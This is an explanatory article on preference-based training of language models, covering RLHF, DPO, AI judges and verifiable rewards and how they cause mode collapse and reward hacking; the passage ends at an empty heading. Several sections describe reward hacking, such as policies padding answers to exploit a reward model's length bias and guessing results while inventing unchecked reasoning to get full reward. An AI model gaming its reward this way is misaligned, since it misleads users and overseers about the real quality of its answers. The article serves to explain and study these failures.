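# Mode collapse and reward hacking in preference-based alignment, and whether adversarial training addresses them

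## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022. Two well-known failures of the method are mode collapse, in which the model ends up giving a few stock outputs although others would be as good or nearly as good, and reward hacking, in which it learns to get high scores without giving good answers. One proposed remedy for both is adversarial training, which sets a second model, or a worst-case term in the training objective, against the model being trained or against whatever scores it.

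A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y to a given prompt x, written π(y|x). Researchers who train language models call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

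Pretraining on text from the web produces a model that is good at continuing web pages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version named George W. Bush and then mentioned the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Post-training is everything developers do next to make such a model useful.

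### From imitation to comparison

This section follows one prompt through training, "How can I improve my sleep quality?", which Lambert also uses. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining and changes only the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors.

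The fine-tuned model gives an answer instead of more questions about sleep. Because it is a probability distribution, sampling from it twice gives two different answers. Suppose answer a is a page with headings, a list of things to do tonight and another of daily habits, and answer b is one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. A human labeller reads both and picks the better one. Judging is easier than writing, so developers can collect many more comparisons than demonstrations for the same effort. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by having labellers rank four to nine answers, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so another labeller would have reversed a good share of the choices in any such dataset.

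A pile of pairs cannot score an answer that no labeller has seen. For that, developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x,y), the score of answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))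 over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer's quality can be placed on a single scale and that disagreement among judges is noise. That is a strong assumption when people want different things from an answer, but it worked well enough for InstructGPT. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labellers, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. Labellers also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

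### What the policy update maximises

In the last stage the policy practises. It samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers that of answers that scored badly. No human looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any labels. For each prompt x the algorithm tries to maximise

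E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of answers y sampled from the policy π. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the SFT model from which the stage began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time it is sampled. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty relative to the reward. At β = 0.1, that answer has to score 0.23 points higher to offset its penalty.

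Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". The standard defence against both reward hacking and mode collapse is thus a single term with one adjustable weight.

The divergence penalty is also less reliable in practice than in theory. There are far too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so programmers estimate it from sampled answers, token by token. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that the details of the estimate matter a good deal. If the simplest estimator is put straight into the loss (the quantity that training minimises) instead of being subtracted from the reward, its gradient averages to zero, so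 the penalty exerts no systematic pull on the model. In their experiments with two models of seven and eight billion parameters, this set-up sometimes made training unstable.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Since Z(x) does not depend on y, π⋆(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The formula can be proved by solving it for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and substituting this into the objective. The reference model cancels, leaving β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ maximizes the objective.

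The optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose the reference model gives the one-sentence answer on sleep four times as often as the page of headings, and the reward model scores the page one point higher. With β = 1, the sentence is still about 1.5 times as likely as the page. With β = 0.5, the page becomes nearly twice as likely as the sentence. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. The exponential factor also pushes the optimum towards few outputs. A real network, trained for a limited time, only approaches this optimum.

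### Leaving out the reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both steps, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. If every reward function has a best policy, then a policy can stand in for the reward function that would have produced it: the reward is β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term β log Z(x) that nobody can calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the term with Z(x) is the same for both. It drops out. What is left is a statement about policies alone:

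P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log[π⋆(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β log[π⋆(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)] )

One can therefore train the policy directly on the recorded pairs to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, using the same kind of loss that trains a reward model. This requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are enough pairs, the result is the same π⋆.

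The equivalence is looser with real data. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can widen that gap while making both answers less likely. Lambert reports that this often happens, with the rejected answer's probability falling further, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear in none of the pairs. He also reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the starting model.

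### Judges and checkers

The scores can also come from a language model, called the AI judge, in a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, introduced the term. Its judge received a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and a written principle from a list called the constitution. The judge's choice went into the dataset in place of a human labeller's, and a reward model was trained on that dataset as before.

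A newer arrangement drops the separate reward model. Instead, the judge scores each answer while the policy trains, often against a rubric, which is a checklist written for that prompt. For the sleep question, the checklist might include whether the answer mentions caffeine and whether it advises seeing a doctor if the trouble persists. Judges make mistakes in applying rubrics, so some developers train the judge first. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that learned to match the median of the scores that several stronger models gave on each criterion.

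AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheaper. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI judgement at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but a bias, such as strong models' known tendency to prefer long answers and text like their own, skews judgements in the same direction every time.

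Verifiable rewards don't rely on judgement. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a short program extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with the key. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. The objective is the one above with a different r, so the formula for the optimum still holds. However, no key exists for the sleep question or for most of what people ask an assistant. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy can get full reward by guessing the result and inventing the reasoning, which the program doesn't check.

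All of these methods are in use, mostly in combination. The open models Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM 3, from Hugging Face, both used DPO in 2025. Their developers took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a tiny one, instead of using human labellers. Nvidia still uses the older method, reinforcement learning against a learned reward, with a mix of human preferences and AI feedback. Shah and colleagues call verifiable rewards the dominant paradigm for improving reasoning. Lambert and his co-workers named the method in 2024 with their model Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with DeepSeek R1, whose last training stage combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. In 2026, developers often train a set of specialist models, more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, and then merge them into one. The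 companies behind ChatGPT and Claude publish no full account of their training methods.

### A joke and a padded answer

An invented example shows how preference training can cause mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety. A reward model gives one pun about a scarecrow 2.1 points and a hundred other jokes 2.0 each. A policy trained only to maximize this score will produce the scarecrow pun every time someone asks for a joke. A person who asks once won't notice a problem, because the joke is good. The repetition becomes apparent only when the same person asks again, or when a million people ask and all get the same pun.

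In the sleep example, labellers tended to choose longer answers, often rightly, because those answers contained more. The reward model therefore learned to reward length as well as content. During the policy update, padding raises the score, so the answers grow longer and the reader has to search for the line about caffeine. In this form of reward hacking, the proxy reward (the number that training maximises) rises while the true reward (the quality that number stands for) falls. Lambert lists length bias among the standard difficulties of RLHF, and Wang and colleagues list verbosity among the typical exploits.

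The scarecrow joke illustrates mode collapse, since it is a good answer that has crowded out the others. The padded answers illustrate reward hacking, and they may all differ from one another and still be bad. Fixing one problem may therefore not fix the other. The KL penalty limits both by restricting how far the policy can move from the reference model, but this also limits what the policy can learn from the preferences. Adversarial training is meant to be more precise, correcting the policy only where it has gone wrong. Does it do this, and for which of the two problems?

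## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

The term mode collapse comes from research on generating images. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, meaning a kind of output that comes up often. In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, produces images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers found that a generator could fool the discriminator while producing only some kinds of image. A generator trained on handwritten digits might draw excellent 1s and 7s but never a 4. Each image looks real on its own, so the gap shows only in a large batch. Because the term first described a failure in a form of adversarial training, there is some reason for caution about using adversarial training to fix it.

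A language model shows mode collapse when it puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs even though others are as good or nearly as good. Sampling many responses to the same prompt shows how concentrated the probability is. Judging the quality of the alternatives is harder because the model no longer produces them. The definition also needs a rule for when two responses count as the same output.

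### Three test prompts

A policy can put nearly all its probability on one answer without having collapsed, if no other answer is as good. When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a good policy answers Canberra nearly every time. Training should produce this kind of narrowing, since a policy that sometimes answered Sydney would be more varied but worse. The good policy can still look varied to someone who compares wording, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" are different strings.

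The prompt "Pick a random number from 1 to 10" has ten equally good answers, so a perfect policy would give each 10% of the time. A policy that answers 7 in 80% of cases and spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining nine numbers has clearly collapsed.

If the prompt instead asks for the number that a member of the public would pick, a policy that gives each number 10% of the time could be more varied than the public, because people may favour some numbers over others. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) call this opposite fault over-dispersion. They define both faults by comparison with a target population, so the same policy can be collapsed against one target and over-dispersed against another.

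The prompt "Write a short story" has countless good answers and no agreed target, and two samples almost never match word for word. A policy could still write a hundred different texts that all tell of a lighthouse keeper who learns to let go. These would count as a hundred distinct outputs if researchers compared the wording, but only one if they compared the plots. Most uses of language models are similarly open-ended, so most findings about mode collapse depend on how the researchers decided what counts as different.

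### Within a prompt, across prompts and on request

Per-prompt diversity is variety among repeated answers to one prompt, and across-prompt diversity is variety among answers to different prompts. A policy that gives each prompt its own fixed reply has no per-prompt diversity but plenty of across-prompt diversity. Conversely, a policy could word its answers differently each time but use the same cheerful opening and list of headings for every topic.

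Whether variety should appear across prompts or across repeated answers to the same prompt depends on the use. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) argues that for contested questions the natural goal is a suitable mix of perspectives across all the prompts that touch on an issue, rather than a change of stance each time someone repeats a request. That is reasonable for a single user, but a model could meet this goal while giving a million people the same view on one question, as long as it leaned the other way on a related one.

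Dierking and colleagues also separate what a model does by default from what it can do when asked. Default collapse means that answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective. Steerability loss means that the model becomes worse at taking another perspective when the user requests it. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default, but switches when it learns that the user is vegan, has a narrow default and full steerability. Users can work around a narrow default by adding a sentence to the prompt, but steerability loss makes this less effective.

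### The measures

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. For a policy, it is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers. In the random-number example, the uniform policy has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.30, and the policy that prefers 7 has an entropy of about 0.94. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outputs, here 10 and about 2.6.

Entropy works well for ten numbers but badly for stories, because it counts every paraphrase as a new output. Researchers also cannot sum over all possible stories, so they must estimate entropy from samples. Skobelev and colleagues note that the usual estimates are too low when the possible outputs far outnumber the samples. For example, sixteen different stories give an estimate of log 16, or 2.77, however many more the policy could write.

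Skobelev and colleagues instead use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(π) = Σ π(y|x)², summed over all answers y

The even policy has a collision probability of 0.10, and the policy that prefers 7 has a collision probability of 0.64. The collision ratio R is the policy's collision probability divided by the target's, here 0.64 / 0.10 = 6.4. Values above 1 indicate mode collapse, and values below 1 indicate over-dispersion. When exact matches are too rare to count, as with stories or programs, a similarity score between 0 and 1 can replace exact matching.

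The collision ratio R depends on how concentrated the answers are, not on which answers they are. If 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no survey question and the policy answers yes 30% of the time, both collision probabilities are 0.58 and R is 1, even though the policy usually gives the minority answer.

For free text, most researchers measure diversity with embeddings. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, so 0 means the answers are identical and values near 1 mean they are unrelated. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used this score and three others, and the scores sometimes disagreed. On story prompts, embedding diversity was 0.54 for an untuned base model and 0.20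 for its fully trained version, but lexical diversity, which counts distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Embeddings can fail to separate different answers too, because two answers that take opposite sides of a question use much the same concepts and can lie close together. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also ran a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. On a set of value-laden prompts called PRISM, the same model's embedding diversity fell by 78%, but its answers still contradicted one another on balance. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

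The Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct outputs from their pairwise similarities. The calculation starts with a K-by-K table of the similarities between K answers, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy, and ranges from 1 to K. For example, two pairs of identical answers, with no similarity between the pairs, have eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0 and a score of 2.

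The term "effective number" can be misleading because a Vendi score near 2 does not necessarily mean that the answers fall into two groups. If sixteen answers all differ slightly, with a similarity of 0.88 between each pair, their score is about 1.9. The score also cannot detect differences that its embedding misses, so its agreement with embedding diversity is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out.

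NoveltyBench, by Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2025), evaluates language models for humanlike diversity. Dierking and colleagues cite it among the evidence that post-training makes responses less varied. A benchmark can standardise comparisons between models, whereas the other measures change with the prompts, the number of samples and the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. But a score for variety alone cannot show whether a model has lost the other answers or would still give them on request.

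### Where in training the variety goes

The best-known early evidence on language models is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024). According to Skobelev and colleagues, it showed that RLHF reduced per-prompt and across-prompt diversity in summarisation on several lexical and semantic measures. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference. Later researchers attributed lost diversity to particular training stages, but usually without separating the effect of the training method from that of the data.

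Karouzos and colleagues could separate them better because the Allen Institute for AI had released the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. They compared 13 versions with seven billion parameters on 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, removed any written reasoning and measured how much the final answers varied.

The versions form three lineages that share one base model. For the Think lineage, SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct lineage, the developers trained the Think model, after its SFT, on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. Both lineages then went through DPO and through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. For the RL-Zero lineage, the developers applied reinforcement learning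 directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think lineage lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference pairs. DPO removed 4 points there and 23 in the Instruct lineage, which had more left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data affects when variety disappears, and that copying two similar teachers reduces it especially sharply. The Instruct results support this, since training on the wider range of sources raised the model's diversity from 38% back up to 62% of the base model's. But its data also differed in other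 ways, such as including function-calling examples and leaving out reasoning traces, and nobody has yet varied only the number of teachers. All of these results also come from one family of fairly small models.

The RL-Zero models preserved variety, with a figure of 93%, but were less accurate than Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50–61% on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Wrong answers are varied, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually lose diversity.

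To find out how much of the loss was of this harmless kind, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests compliance with formatting instructions, 83% of the drop persisted among correct answers, so most of it was a real loss. The share was 57–64% on the mathematics tasks. On the programming tasks, it was 38% for MBPP and below 10% for HumanEval, where nearly all the apparent collapse was therefore harmless.

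Losing variety among correct answers matters in practice because developers often sample many answers and take a majority vote. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The model with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15% from voting over 16 samples, and the other gained 7%. Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the samples contained the same misconception.

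For stories, which have no answer key, the base model's 16 responses per prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, while the final Think and Instruct models both scored about 2.6. However, an AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. These figures show concentration but don't establish mode collapse, because the judge considered most of the lost stories worse. There must be many good stories unlike the ones these models now write, but a comparison with a weak base model cannot reveal them.

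### Narrow defaults and lost perspectives

Dierking and colleagues avoided the problem of quality by choosing questions with two defensible answers. Their dataset, CDEval, contains 2,953 everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. They then tested the copies on held-out questions, including all those on work and family.

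With SFT on Llama-3.1, default collapse was complete, and the final models chose the trained side on 100% of held-out questions. Before training, the model could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of questions. Afterwards, it could do so on only 0.9%. The models' ability to recognise which answer expressed a given view also fell, from 76% to 11%.

The loss was milder when the models wrote their own answers. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, with 7 for full agreement with the requested side. When the models were told to argue against the side they were trained to favor, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above the neutral 4. At that stage, the same models almost never picked the opposing option when given two choices. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a model look far less flexible than it is in conversation.

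RLHF gave a similar result for defaults. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, models chose the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and on 92% at β = 0.001. When 25% of the preference labels favoured the other side, models trained with the weakest penalty still chose the trained side on 93% of questions. When 45% did, the figure was 70%. Preference training can thus turn a modest majority among labellers into near-unanimity in the model.

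The evidence on steerability under RLHF is less consistent. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster with weaker penalties, as expected. In free text, it fell with longer training instead, and some runs with strong penalties ended up the least steerable. The multiple-choice results are also shaky, because the models put on average only 13–41% of their probability on the two answer letters being compared, and each setting had only one training run.

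Dierking and colleagues recovered much of the lost steerability by training the collapsed SFT models only to recognise which answer matched a stated view. Steerability returned to 95% on the held-out questions, and the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of them. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, which may account for part of the gain.

The link between recognising a view and adopting it also looks weaker on other data. On Pew survey questions about politics, one-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

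### Too much variety

Skobelev and colleagues prompted four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. They then compared the collision probability of each model's answers with that of real respondents from the same group. For three of the models, the median ratio of model to human collision probability was between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers had roughly one-third to two-thirds of the human variety. The ratio was close to 1 for the smallest Qwen model.

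Skobelev and colleagues found over-dispersion in code. They sampled 32 programs per programming problem from each model and compared their structure with that of accepted human solutions. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than the human solutions, while both Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike.

They then fine-tuned the models on the human answers by ordinary imitation. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On the programming problems, the medians moved towards 1 from above and below. However, a little fine-tuning could move the ratio away from 1. The small Qwen model's ratio started at about 1 and rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

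There is a mathematical reason to expect the improvement. If p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Collision probability is the average, over pairs of answers, of a number between 0 and 1. The two averages therefore differ by at most the distance between the two distributions of pairs, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by the square root on the right. Imitation training lowers the divergence under that root, so with enough data the variety of the model's answers must approach the human level.

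The guarantee is weak for long texts because divergence adds up over tokens, and once the total exceeds 1 the bound no longer limits the gap. Skobelev and colleagues did not estimate the divergence for whole programs, so the evidence for programs is only experimental.

### Where the studies disagree

The results on imitation seem to conflict most sharply. Imitation destroyed most of the variety in the Think lineage that Karouzos and colleagues studied, while Skobelev and colleagues used it to fix mode collapse. The difference lies mainly in what the models imitated. The Think model copied two AI teachers that give similar answers, so its own answers became narrow. The model in the second study copied thousands of survey respondents who disagree with one another, and learned to vary its answers in the same proportions. Measured against its own teachers, the Think model might not count as collapsed.

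Skobelev and colleagues did not test whether the fix would survive preference training. They concede that the best policy under a KL-penalised reward can differ in variety from the human target even with unlimited data. There is some reason to doubt that the fix would survive, since in the Instruct lineage DPO removed 23 points of diversity after broader imitation had restored some of it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the missing answers are still in the model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time cannot solve the problem. In their main experiment, making the Think models answer without reasoning first lowered accuracy and did not restore variety. But removing the reasoning differs from asking for another perspective, and Dierking and colleagues found that models could often still argue for the other side in their own words. How much variety a collapsed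 model seems to have lost therefore depends on whether one samples it repeatedly or tells it what to vary.

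## Why preference optimisation concentrates on few outputs

A policy can collapse even when its reward model is exactly right, because the training objective favours a few outputs. Without a KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward, which rises whenever probability moves from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one. The best policy therefore gives the top-scoring answer every time, as with the scarecrow pun. The pun led the other jokes by 0.1 points, but a lead of 0.001 would produce the same policy. The best policy can vary its answers only when several are exactly tied for the top score, since the expected reward is then the same however it divides probability among them.

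### A 60/40 split

A KL penalty softens this. In the formula for the penalised optimum, Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers a and b to the same prompt:

π⋆(a) / π⋆(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives *a* and *b* equally often, and 60% of people prefer *a*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns this gap. At β = 1, the policy gives *a* 1.5 times as often as *b*, or 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so the ratio is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 and the policy gives *a* 98.3% of the time.

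The reward model represents the disagreement correctly, so this is not reward hacking. The proxy reward equals the true reward, and training raises both. But the answer that 40% of people prefer now appears about once in 59 samples, and the effective number of outputs has dropped from 1.96 to 1.09.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example in which this loss would hurt. For a hard geometry problem, 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. A policy that tries coordinates 40% of the time will almost certainly try them at least once in 16 attempts, while one that tries them 1.7% of the time has a 24% chance of doing so.

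### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum and colleagues prove the general rule. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, the best policy under RLHF or DPO is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

The score gap is ln p − ln(1−p), and only the gap matters, so the two scores can be set to ln p and ln(1−p). Putting ln p into exp(r/β) gives p^(1/β). Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The table gives the majority answer's share when the reference model is evenly split.

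| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues apply the rule to two synonyms, where nobody strongly prefers either word, and predict that the best policy will nearly always use one of them. With a 51/49 preference split, this is right at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the policy would still use both words often.

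Setting β to 1 reproduces people's preferences only if the reference model is evenly split. If it already gives the majority answer 80% of the time, a 60% preference raises this to 86%. A β of 1 also allows too many bad answers, because an answer that 90% of people reject would still appear 10% of the time. Developers therefore have good reason to sharpen the distribution somewhat by using a smaller β. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this is probably random error. Where it is, raising the majority's share removes the errors, as a majority vote would. But a single label doesn't show whether a dissenting rater was careless or had different taste.

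Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. The penalty combines two terms:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first term, the policy's entropy, rewards variety, and the second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Both have the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to learn more from the preferences also weakens the only term that favours variety. It is odd to call the penalty itself the cause, since without it the optimum is a single answer. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues fit this account. When they kept the weight on the reference term at 0.1 and raised only the weight on entropy, a seven-billion-parameter model's answers became more varied in meaning and viewpoint, though quality eventually fell.

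The rule describes a perfectly trained policy, which real training does not achieve. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, when 45% of the labels favoured the minority side, the rule predicts that a policy at β = 0.001 would put practically all its probability on the majority side, but the models chose that side on only 70% of questions. The comparison is rough, because their figure counts questions rather than probabilities, but it suggests that the rule predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

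### Small gaps and unequal starting points

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call a policy multimodal if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. They argue that under common settings the optimal policy, which training would reach with unlimited computation and perfect optimisation, is often not multimodal, so collapse can be the correct solution to the problem developers set.

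Their first case is two answers that are equally likely under the reference model but have different scores. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The size of the effect on an answer's share of outputs depends on β and the number of alternatives. Suppose the reference model produces the scarecrow pun and each of its hundred alternatives equally often, and the pun scores 0.1 higher than each of them. At β = 0.1, the pun's share is only 2.6%, because the alternatives are still more likely in total. At β = 0.01, its share is 99.5%.

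With verifiable rewards, correct answers often have equal scores but different starting probabilities. The exponential factor is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same as in the reference model for any β. If the reference model gives a common proof 15 times as often as a rare one, the best policy does too. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning models, which neglect rare but valid solutions. This is a weaker form of collapse, because the objective fails to widen the range of correct answers but doesn't narrow it.

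When two answers differ in both score and starting probability, β determines which one the policy favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more common answer has a score of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the rarer one has a score of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. Lowering β from a high value towards this point reduces the policy's preference for the common answer, and lowering it further concentrates the policy on the higher-scoring one.

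Other researchers blame the direction in which training measures the KL divergence. Maximising the penalised reward amounts to minimising the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π⋆), which averages over the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy never gives doesn't appear in that average, so dropping it raises the divergence only a little. If the target gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a policy that only ever gives the first has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Its forward KL, KL(π⋆ ‖ π), averages over the target's answers and is infinite. Lambert accordingly describes reinforcement learning as mode-seeking. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour of GRPO to this tendency. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt, and the paper reports that it concentrates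 on one solution once it has found it and stops exploring others.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters only when the policy cannot match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A flexible policy can reach the target from either direction, and in the 60/40 example at β = 0.1 the target itself gives the preferred output a probability of 98.3%. The penalised objective can also have a broader target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a target with two peaks is the exact optimum under a suitable reward, which is positive for outputs that the reference model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. Ordinary preference scores don't include this correction.

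The experiments partly support the theory. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to produce a random number that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They tried the ordinary objective with several values of β and several random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the untrained model already preferred. But the two answers earn equal rewards, so the optimum keeps the untrained model's ratio between them. These runs collapsed further than the theory predicts, and the few that settled on 2 went against it, so the optimum alone cannot explain the results.

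The effect was smaller in open-ended chat. After GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real users' prompts, diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while the variety of word sequences rose. The average number of distinct answers fell only from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with a similar algorithm, well within the margin of error. Their drug-design experiments mainly tested a remedy, which found about 4% more high-scoring molecules on one task, so they provide little evidence about the cause.

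### Does a nonzero probability rule out collapse?

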